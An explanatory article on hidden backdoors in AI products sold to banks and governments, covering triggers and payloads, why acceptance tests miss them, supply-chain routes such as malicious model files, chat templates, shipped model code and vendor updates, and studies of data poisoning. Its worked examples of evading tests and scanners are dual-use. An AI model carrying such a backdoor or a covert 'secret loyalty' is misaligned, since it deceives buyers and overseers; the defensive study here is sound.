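# Backdoors in AI systems sold across borders to banks and governments

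## What a backdoor in a purchased AI system is

A backdoor in an AI system is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put there and that stays dormant until a condition they chose is met. In ordinary software, a backdoor is a covert way round a login or an encryption scheme, and it sits in code that a programmer could in principle read. An AI model has much less code to read because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A backdoor can be in those numbers even if none of the product's code looks suspicious.

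*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI products. The paper considered customers who pay someone else to train a model or who download a finished one. Many banks and government bodies are now such customers, and their staff use these systems often. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Most of what researchers know about backdoors comes from models they altered themselves, and whether anyone has confirmed one in a commercial product is a separate question.

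### What the buyer receives

Suppose a vendor in country A sells a payment-screening model to a bank in country B and a customs authority in country C. The vendor built the product by adapting a general model, called a base model, from a developer in country D. Each payment message contains the names of the parties, their banks, the amount, and a free-text line in which the payer states what the money is for. The product reads the message and outputs either "release" or "hold for review". The bank wants to stop money laundering and payments to people under sanctions. The customs authority wants to find importers whose payments do not match the goods they declared.

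Both buyers get a model, the software around it and a service that continues for years. The software converts each payment message into a form the model accepts, adds the vendor's written instructions and passes the answer to the buyer's own systems. The service continues because launderers change their habits and governments change their sanctions lists. A vendor update is any change the vendor makes after the sale to weights, code, instructions or settings. In 2025, Australia and agencies of seven other countries issued joint guidance, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance lists the components of such a system as training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and warns that an attacker could exploit weaknesses in any of them.

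The bank buys a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's machines and is reached over a network. The customs authority uses a self-hosted model, which runs on machines the authority controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term "query access" for cases where an attacker can only submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions, as with a model in a provider's cloud. The bank also has only query access to the model it buys.

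| What the buyer can see | Hosted (the bank) | Self-hosted (the customs authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to inputs of its own choosing | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes, as files of numbers |
| Software around the model | Only the part on the bank's side | Yes, though perhaps only as compiled programs |
| Changes since the last test | Only if the vendor announces them or the answers shift | Yes, by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change when the file does) |
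| Training data and the history of the base model | Only what the vendor discloses | Only what the vendor discloses |

The bank can therefore order only a black-box audit, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. The customs authority can order a white-box audit, in which the auditor also examines the weights and the model's internal activity. Self-hosting doesn't help with the last row of the table, because a file of weights doesn't record who trained the model or on what data.

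The difference between the two buyers grows after the sale. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and to test each new version before use. The customs authority can follow that advice as long as the vendor cannot alter the files remotely. The bank can follow it only if the vendor announces every change and keeps the old version running while the bank tests the new one.

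### Trigger, payload and poisoning

A small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows the parts of a backdoor. Khilar trained a language model to name capital cities and to stay correct when the user suggests a wrong answer. But Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question in a fraction of the training examples, and made agreement with the user the right answer in those. When a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the resulting model answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the phrase comes first.

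The phrase is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates a backdoor. The false agreement is the payload, which is what the system does once the backdoor is active. Khilar used poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. NIST also counts interference with the training process or the weights as poisoning, calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and notes that some writers use "trojan" for much the same thing.

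In the payment case, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the free-text line, a date, or a certain pair of countries. The payload might be the answer "release", whatever else the message contains. NIST points out that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because users who set it off by chance would grow suspicious. Someone must also put the trigger in the model's input at the right moment. In NIST's survey of attacks on predictive models, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. Controlling the later inputs is difficult for many products, but in payment screening this requirement is easy to meet because the payer writes the free-text line and may be the very person the screening is meant to catch.

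### The formal definition

Write f for the clean model that an honest vendor would have delivered, and f′ for the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input, T(x) the same input with the trigger in it, and g(x) the output that the attacker wants. The altered model has a backdoor when

f′(x) = f(x) on ordinary inputs, and

f′(T(x)) = g(x) on triggered inputs.

The first line holds only approximately in practice, because the altered training also slightly changes the model's ordinary behaviour. Gu and colleagues state the second line more generally, using a yes-or-no function that marks any input with the attacker's chosen property. That property can be a date or a combination of facts as well as an inserted phrase. They also require the output to differ from the honest model's, since an attacker gains nothing from a phrase that releases a payment f would have released anyway.

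Researchers can train a clean model to compare with a backdoored one. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the altered weights. They had Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), sort news stories by subject, and measured how far its internal score for the attacker's label rose relative to its score for the true one. Across three attacks, the trigger alone moved this margin by 0.3 to 0.7 in the clean model, and the altered weights alone moved it by 0.0 to 2.9 on stories without the trigger. Together they moved it by roughly 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that shift appeared only when the two were combined. A bank that tests the altered model without the trigger sees only the effect of the altered weights, the shift of 0.0 to 2.9, and has no clean model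 to measure it against.

### Two measures, and the one that buyers test

Researchers describe a backdoored model by two numbers, one for each line of the definition. If y is the correct answer to x, then

clean accuracy = the share of ordinary test inputs for which f′(x) = y, and

attack success rate = the share of triggered test inputs for which f′(T(x)) = g(x).

A buyer who does not fully trust the supplier will test the model before accepting it. Gu and colleagues describe a rule in which the buyer sets a target accuracy and accepts the model if it reaches that target on examples the supplier has not seen. The target may come from experience, from a simpler model that the buyer trained in-house, or from a service contract. The rule does not involve T, so a model with an attack success rate of 100% passes on the same terms as a model with a rate of zero.

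In their experiment with US traffic signs, an honestly trained network had an average accuracy of 90.0%. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker as its trigger, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on ordinary signs, but classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. The third would have beaten the honest network in a tender judged on average accuracy. The averages conceal some damage, though. The second network recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the honest one, so a buyer who set a target for each class of sign might well have rejected it, but without learning that it had been sabotaged.

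Spam filtering is closer to payment screening, since both sort messages that strangers write. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) reports a backdoored filter with 97.3% precision on ordinary mail (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and an attack success rate of 100%. For the capital-cities models, Khilar reports a clean accuracy of about 0.88, which a stealthy backdoor does not change, and an attack success rate near 1.00. These are small models on simple tasks, but the gap in the acceptance rule is the same at any model size because it comes from what the buyer measures.

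Adding triggered inputs to the test would close the gap, but the bank would have to guess the trigger. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years. The bank is also unlikely to find the phrase by chance in past payments. If it occurs once in ten million real payments, a test on 10,000 of them has about one chance in a thousand of including it, and the single wrong answer would then lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 of a percentage point. Auditors have better methods than guessing, but how well those methods work is disputed.

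### What is not a backdoor

Models without backdoors also fail on unusual inputs. Small changes to an image can make a sound network misread it, and Gu and colleagues treat such cases as bugs in non-malicious models. Poor training data also skews answers, and New Zealand's NCSC and its partners list that risk as something other than an intentional attack. A backdoor differs from these accidental flaws because someone intended it, but outputs alone seldom reveal intent. If the screening model releases every payment that mentions a certain port, the cause may be a planted rule or a gap in the vendor's examples, and the bank would see the same result either way. Anyone who alleges a backdoor because of odd behaviour therefore needs some evidence of how that behaviour arose.

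An open usage restriction is deliberate but not hidden. The vendor in country A may write into the contract that the product stops working when the licence lapses, or when A's export rules require it. The customs authority may find that term unacceptable, but it can read the term, negotiate it or decline to buy. The mechanism that stops the product would be a backdoor if the vendor left it out of the contract and the manuals.

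Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish backdoors from systematic political bias, such as a steady sympathy for one government's positions. Such bias shows in ordinary use, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics, but a backdoor stays inactive during this questioning. What they call a secret loyalty is harder to classify. It is an undisclosed, deliberately instilled disposition of a model to advance the interests of one actor, its principal. Such a model needs no particular trigger, because it works out how to serve the principal in each situation. They consider this the most severe long-term threat, though they judged the models of the time not yet capable of it.

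Prompt injection, finally, leaves the model as the vendor made it. An application combines untrusted text with instructions its designer wrote, and an attacker hides their own instructions in that text. For example, a payer might use the free-text line of a payment to tell the model to approve it. A backdoor's trigger can appear in the same line, but it can be text that means nothing to anyone. An investigator with a clean copy of the model could tell the two apart, because injected instructions may well work on the clean copy, while a trigger has almost no effect on it. Zeng and colleagues, for example, measured a shift of 0.3 to 0.7.

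### What a buyer should do

There are four views on how the bank and the customs authority should handle a risk that their usual test cannot measure. Some people would choose suppliers by who controls them, excluding any company that a hostile government could direct. Others would search the model's answers, weights and internal activity for hidden behaviour. A third group wants the vendor in A and the developer in D to prove how they made the model, with signed statements about data, code and weights that the buyer can check. A fourth would assume that any purchased model may be compromised, and arrange the work around it to limit the damage from a wrong "release".

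## How hidden functions enter through code, packaging and updates

The vendor in country A writes only a small part of the payment-screening product. It downloads the base model, either from the developer in country D or from a third party that has repackaged it, and many open-source packages that other people maintain. Whenever the vendor prepares a release, a set of machines called a build system automatically fetches, tests and assembles these parts, then signs the result. The customs authority installs the finished package on its own server. For the bank, the vendor installs it on its own machines.

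Someone can alter the product at each of these steps without touching the weights. An attacker could change the base model's files before the vendor downloads them, tamper with a software package, take over the build system, or replace the release on the server from which customers download it. After the sale, anyone who can send updates can alter the product again. These changes may require no knowledge of machine learning. A programmer can add one line of code to the software around the model that makes the product answer "release" whenever the free-text line contains a chosen phrase, without running the model. A reviewer with the source code could find the addition, but the vendor may not give the code to either buyer.

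### Model files that run code when loaded

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but some file formats also let it carry code. For years, most developers who used PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function named in the file, and by default it accepts almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run while the weights are loading, before anyone has asked the model a question.

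In February 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog reported that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing open-weight models, contained files that ran malicious code when loaded. One opened a connection to an outside server, through which a stranger could control the machine that loaded it. JFrog thought that other researchers testing the site's defences might have uploaded some of the files.

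The formats and the site have changed since then. Hugging Face promotes safetensors, a format that holds the numbers and a short description of their layout and has no instruction for calling a function. In January 2025 PyTorch's developers changed its standard loading command to accept plain weights and refuse other function calls unless the user overrides it. Hugging Face also added scanners from outside security companies to its own. Scanners still miss some malicious files. In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models on the site with damaged pickle files. Hugging Face's own scanner had failed to flag them, although the malicious instructions at the start of each file still ran.

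If the vendor in A loaded such a file, the bank would probably notice nothing, because the extra instructions could leave the weights unchanged and the model would screen payments as before. The customs authority would be more likely to notice, because its server has no reason to contact an unknown address and a firewall log would show the attempt.

### From the Trivy scanner to the LiteLLM gateway

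In March 2026 attackers took over a security scanner and used it to reach LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models. Such a gateway stores the keys to the model accounts it serves and handles every request. The vendor in A might well use one to send the bank's payment messages to the model.

The scanner was Trivy, which checks software for known flaws. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February, when the intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build jobs and extracted an access token, a string that works like a password. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the intruders kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of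 the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems, so a project that asked for an old version received new code instead. That code collected credentials before running the real scan, so the usual report appeared and the build finished normally.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, acknowledge three causes of the compromise that followed: the build system did not require a particular version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers apparently used the stolen credentials to bypass the build system and upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download packages. The first appeared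 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's public source code was clean throughout, so an auditor who read it would have found nothing wrong.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys and other secrets. In the second version it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. This kind of theft begins at once, so it does not fit the definition of a backdoor, but another part of the malware does. The public advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), describes a component that installed itself as a "System Telemetry Service" and contacted an outside address for further instructions, so it could wait until its operators had a use for the machine. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the attackers mistakenly made each copy of the second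 version start further copies, and the resulting overload exposed the attack.

Estimates of the exposure differ because investigators counted different things. FutureSearch, a company that reported the malware to PyPI, found 2,337 packages on the registry that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had version rules that would have accepted a malicious release. It also counted 46,996 downloads of the two releases in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and an exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes. The two accounts also differ on when PyPI blocked the files. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, so neither total is a count of victims.

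In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive of 433,909 files and found material from 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500 and stressed that exposure does not prove a breach. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

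CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that intruders had also used the poisoned Trivy scanner to enter a European Commission cloud account. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the contents of emails. Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says* quotes one reason for that conclusion, which is that the Commission had received the compromised version "through normal software update channels".

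LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but an intruder got malicious code through the new process in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May and did not cancel. On 10 October the intruder used the key to enter an internal tool, which contained a token that gave owner-level access to all the company's code. The intruder used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. Releases normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. On 21 October the intruder pointed the process at a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

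In the second supply chain attack on LiteLLM in 2026, the malware came through the official pipeline, and the public container images also contained it. The security company Wiz observed the attacker testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, and checking whether they gave access to AI models, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

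The investigators described no malware that changed a model's answers in any of these attacks. The bank's payments would have gone through screening as usual, and the bank would have learned of the theft only from the vendor, the press or the later use of something stolen. The screening itself would be at risk afterwards, because an intruder who holds the vendor's cloud credentials may be able to replace the hosted product's weights or instructions weeks after the vendor has removed the malicious package.

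### The chat template

A language model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A small program called a chat template builds that sequence each time someone uses the model, marking which words come from the user and which from the vendor. The template often comes in the same file as the weights, and people who download the file usually assume it is only formatting.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that the template can carry a backdoor by itself. Write m for the conversation, C(m) for the text that the honest template produces from it, and C′(m) for the output of the altered one. Then

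C′(m) = a hidden instruction followed by C(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and

C′(m) = C(m), otherwise.

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs completely unchanged, because the weights and the text they receive are the same. An acceptance test that doesn't include the trigger will therefore show no difference.

Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models from seven families, using four programs for running them. On triggered questions, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, attempts to make the models include a web address chosen by the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers also tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, in 3,868 episodes. The hidden instruction redirected the agents' use of tools and got past every defence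 against prompt injection that the two test suites offered. Those defences inspect outside input, such as the text a payer writes. In this attack, the outside text contains only a harmless-looking phrase, and the template adds the hidden instruction ahead of the vendor's own.

The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated scans. Fogel and colleagues note that scanners on the main distribution sites mainly look for files that run unsafe code when loaded, such as pickles, and do little to check what a template makes a model do. Developers typically release their models in a large format, and volunteers compress them into the smaller files that many people use. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format. A checksum is of limited use for these files because it shows only that the downloaded file matches the volunteer's upload.

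A template is easier to check than the weights because it is readable text. The customs authority can extract the template from the model file and compare it with the one the developer in D published. Without that original, a reader could miss the backdoor, which takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may run to hundreds and resembles legitimate code. The bank cannot make this comparison, and it would see a correct answer on every payment except those in which the payer had written the phrase.

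### Program code shipped with a model

To run a model, a computer needs its weights and a description of the calculation they belong to. Standard software already includes that description for common designs, but developers of new designs often ship their own program code, which the user must run to load the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. The paper also cites a survey of five sharing sites that found more than 45,000 collections of model files with code that runs automatically. None of the sites isolates that code from the rest of the machine.

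In an experiment, Li and colleagues hid an attack in the code shipped with a model, aimed at a buyer who trains the model further on private data. Organisations often do this training on their own machines so that the data never leaves the building. The code looked like an ordinary description of the model, but during training it searched the buyer's data for strings that resembled passwords, identity numbers or other secrets, and made the model memorise each one together with a lookup phrase. Once the model was in service, the attacker sent the phrases as ordinary questions and read the secrets in the answers. A short code in each answer let the attacker tell a real secret from one the model had made up.

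The backdoor sends nothing out during training, so disconnecting the training machine from the internet does not stop it. It also adds nothing directly to the error figure engineers watch during training, although it can shift that figure gradually. In the standard set-up, Li and colleagues trained a model of about three billion weights to summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and the attack recovered more than 98% of the target secrets character for character. They report that it also got past the code audits they tried.

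Suppose the customs authority trains its screening model further on old declarations that contain importers' account numbers. The attack, as the researchers tested it, needs a model that answers in free text and an attacker who can question it. A product that returns only "release" or "hold for review" reveals almost nothing. But if the authority also used the model for a public help desk, anyone who knew the lookup phrases could collect the account numbers, and staff would see only some odd questions in the log. The bank faces a similar risk if the vendor trains one hosted model on several customers' payments.

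### Updates after the sale

A buyer who examines every file on the day of delivery has checked only that version. The payment product needs regular changes, and each one gives whoever controls the update a chance to add something new. The part that changes determines what the two buyers can notice.

| What the vendor changes | What the bank can notice | What the customs authority can notice |
|---|---|---|
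| Program code | Errors, or answers that shift | New checksums, and unexpected network connections |
| Weights | Different answers on payments it tests repeatedly | A new checksum, and different answers |
| Hidden instructions | Different answers only | The new wording, if the text is on its server |
| Settings | A change in the share of payments held, if it is large | The new values, if they are on its server |

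The best-known malicious code update came from SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The security company CrowdStrike later found that intruders had placed a program on SolarWinds' build system that swapped in an altered source file when Orion was compiled. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, so from March 2020 customers received the update from the real vendor with a valid signature. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The implant lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted its operators in traffic that resembled Orion's own. The operators pursued only a small share of these customers, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count in February 2021.

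The update did come from SolarWinds, so checking its signature would not have revealed the implant. Delaying installation would have helped little more. PyPI advises programmers to wait a few days before installing a new release, and a three-day wait would have protected them from all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which registries removed within hours. But SolarWinds' customers would have had to wait about nine months, until the security company FireEye exposed the implant in December 2020. A bank that waits that long to update its payment screening will miss new laundering methods and new sanctions.

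An update can also replace the weights while the product keeps its name and interface. The bank would then be using a model that its acceptance test didn't cover. To detect this, the bank could send the same few thousand old payments every week and compare the answers. This would reveal a broad change but probably not a new backdoor, and legitimate updates can also change some answers. The customs authority's checksum would show that the file had changed, but not whether the change was benign.

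Changing the system prompt, the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, is quicker than retraining the model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and changed the system prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. This is xAI's own account, and it does not name the person, but the company's promise of measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests an insider. xAI also said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

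Users noticed the change within hours because it affected public conversations on many subjects. It had no trigger and was hardly hidden, so it was not a backdoor in the sense used here, but someone with the same access could have added one. An insider at the vendor in A could add an instruction for the model to release any payment whose free-text line contains a certain phrase, then delete the instruction once the payment had cleared. The bank would have a record of one wrong answer, but the only evidence of its cause would be in the vendor's logs.

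Changes to settings are the least conspicuous. Many screening products give each payment a risk score and hold those above a threshold, and the vendor can raise that threshold for a single pair of countries without changing the weights or the instructions. If a bank sends 100,000 payments a day, the product holds 2% of them, and each payment is an independent case, the daily number of holds will vary around 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 44. A new threshold that lets five more payments through each day would not stand out in that total. The bank could detect the change by tracking holds separately for each pair of countries, if the affected pair has enough traffic for five missing holds to look unusual.

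## How hidden behaviour enters through training data and weights

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights instead of its code, templates or settings. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on a set of examples. It adjusts them in the same way whether the vendor chose an example or an outsider planted it. Anyone who can add examples, or who runs the training, can therefore insert a backdoor.

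Different companies carry out different stages of this training. The developer in country D first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. It then post-trains the model on smaller, better-controlled data to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The vendor in A then fine-tunes the model, training it further on payment messages. Poisoned data can enter at any stage, so a buyer needs to know whether later training on clean data removes the hidden behaviour it causes.

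### One set of weights for two goals

Honest training searches for the weights θ that make the total error on clean examples as small as possible. An attacker adds a second sum, so that training minimises

E(θ) = Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples + λ Σ ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), g(x)) over triggered examples.

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that is close to zero when the model confidently gives the answer in the training data and large when it confidently gives a different one. The factor λ sets how much the attacker's examples count. For an attacker who only adds examples to the data, λ = 1. The two sums require different answers, but to different inputs, so one set of weights can make both small.

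A toy version of the payment-screening model has a risk score with only three parts:

s = −4 + 8a + wt.

The value of a is 1 if the payment fits a laundering pattern, and t is 1 if the free-text line contains a certain phrase; otherwise each is 0. The model converts s into a probability of "hold", 1/(1 + e^−s), and holds the payment if that exceeds one half. Suppose the vendor trains on 10,000 past payments, none of which contains the phrase. An ordinary payment gets a 1.8% probability of "hold" and a suspicious one gets 98.2%. The loss is about 0.018 per payment and 181.5 in total, whatever the value of w, because t is 0 in every example.

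Now an attacker adds 20 suspicious payments that contain the phrase and carry the label "release".

| | w = 0 | w = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the 10,000 clean payments | 181.5 | 181.5 |
| Error on the 20 poisoned payments | 80.4 | 0.4 |
| Suspicious payment without the phrase | Held | Held |
| Suspicious payment with the phrase | Held | Released |

Training will drive w down to about −8 or lower, since this removes nearly all the error on the poisoned examples and adds none on the clean ones. A real model has no separate number for the phrase. Each of its weights affects many tasks, so learning the poisoned examples slightly changes other answers. But clean data still provides very little information about inputs it does not contain.

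The attack fails if enough of the honest data contains the trigger. Suppose 30 of the genuinely suspicious payments, labelled "hold", had contained the phrase, alongside the attacker's 20 labelled "release". Training minimises total error, so the model would give such payments a 60% probability of "hold" and would go on holding them. An attacker therefore has a second reason to pick a rare trigger, besides the risk that users set it off by chance.

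### BadNets and the retrained traffic-sign model

In 2017, Gu and colleagues created backdoors by copying some of the training images, adding a trigger to the copies, changing their labels and training the network on both the original and altered images. They explain the result by imagining a second network that only detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. The customer has specified the network's design, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to use training to fit the detector into the weights of the first.

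The paper BadNets tested a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. It tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 of a percentage point, and the attack never failed on more than 0.09% of triggered images. Some of the network's filters responded specifically to the trigger. The paper also tested a US traffic-sign model that read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It found three groups of artificial neurons in that model that became active only when the sticker was present.

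The neurons that detect the sticker matter to anyone who adapts somebody else's model. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrains it to recognise Swedish ones, using only clean images. As was common practice, the user kept the earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the last three from scratch. They also made stronger versions of the attack by amplifying the signals into the sticker-detecting neurons before the user downloaded the network.

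| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| An honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| A backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with signals multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, with signals multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The plain backdoored version was again more accurate than the clean one on ordinary signs. Gu and colleagues measured only a loss of accuracy on Swedish signs, not a particular wrong answer, so the surviving effect was cruder than the original attack. The user had also left the layers containing the detector unchanged. A vendor that retrains every layer might do more damage to the backdoor, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

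### A backdoor that appears when the buyer adapts the model

The Swedish network inherited a backdoor that was already active in the US one. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image models whose backdoor does nothing until the buyer has adapted the model. The buyer in their scenario uses prompt learning, a method that takes little compute, leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small addition to every input. For images, this is a frame of pixels around each picture.

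The attacker supplies only the base model and has no part in the buyer's work, so they have to anticipate it. They first imitate the buyer by learning a frame on similar images. Then they hold that frame fixed and adjust the base model's weights to minimise

γ × (error on framed images with the trigger, against the attacker's label) + β × (error on framed images without it) + α × (error on the base model's original task).

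They repeat both steps once. The objective is the same as for other backdoors, except that the clean part is split in two because the model must appear to work normally both before and after adaptation. Yang and colleagues removed terms to see what each contributed. With the trigger term alone, the attack succeeded every time, but accuracy fell to 10.48% on the buyer's task and 3.13% on the original one, so any buyer would have rejected the model. Removing only the third term cut accuracy on the original task to 5.78%.

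With all three terms, one adapted model labelled 98.66% of triggered pictures as "automobile", compared with 12.44% for a clean model adapted the same way. Before adaptation, the trigger pushed pictures into the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. Even if the vendor in A had known the trigger and tested it on the base model when it was downloaded, it would have found nothing wrong.

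After adaptation, the poisoned base model also reached 91.04% accuracy on the buyer's task, against 51.58% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A buyer comparing two suppliers on this task would have preferred the poisoned model. That model's accuracy on the original task was about four points lower, so a buyer who checked the published score might have asked why.

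The attacker needs a fair idea of what the buyer will do with the model. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.50%. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems, and that it depends on the victim using prompt learning. *BadBone* tests only image classifiers. A vendor that fine-tunes a language model on payment messages changes the weights themselves, and the paper does not establish that the attack would work in that case.

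### Two hundred and fifty documents

The attackers in these experiments control the training, whereas an outsider can only leave text where a developer may collect it. The usual assumption was that an outsider would need to supply some percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary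 text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. Text was already visibly broken at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

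In the toy payment model, raising the number of clean payments from 10,000 to a million would leave w at −8, because payments without the phrase do not affect it. This may explain why the dose stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. In a payment model, that would cause an error in the bank's software, and somebody would investigate. A useful backdoor has to produce a valid, plausible answer that is wrong only in the attacker's favour. Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German in a partly trained model of 6.9 billion weights. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but further clean training slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, or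 whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one crude behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights, and is not an estimate of how many it would take to corrupt a payment-screening product.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the vendor's situation in A. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed, so a vendor can't count on a large archive of legitimate payment records to cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones.

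Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider's text would first have to get through the developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, using stored copies of pages so as not to post anything real. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of a well-documented open dataset. The chance for an average page is the product:

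0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments. Automated posting can handle that volume. Commercial developers may filter more strictly, and some now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted factual claims, so gibberish, the easiest payload to teach, may also be the easiest to filter out. Banerjee and Aarne cite one report of an outsider's text in public code repositories reaching the training data of a commercial model, DeepSeek R1.

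### Sleeper Agents and safety training

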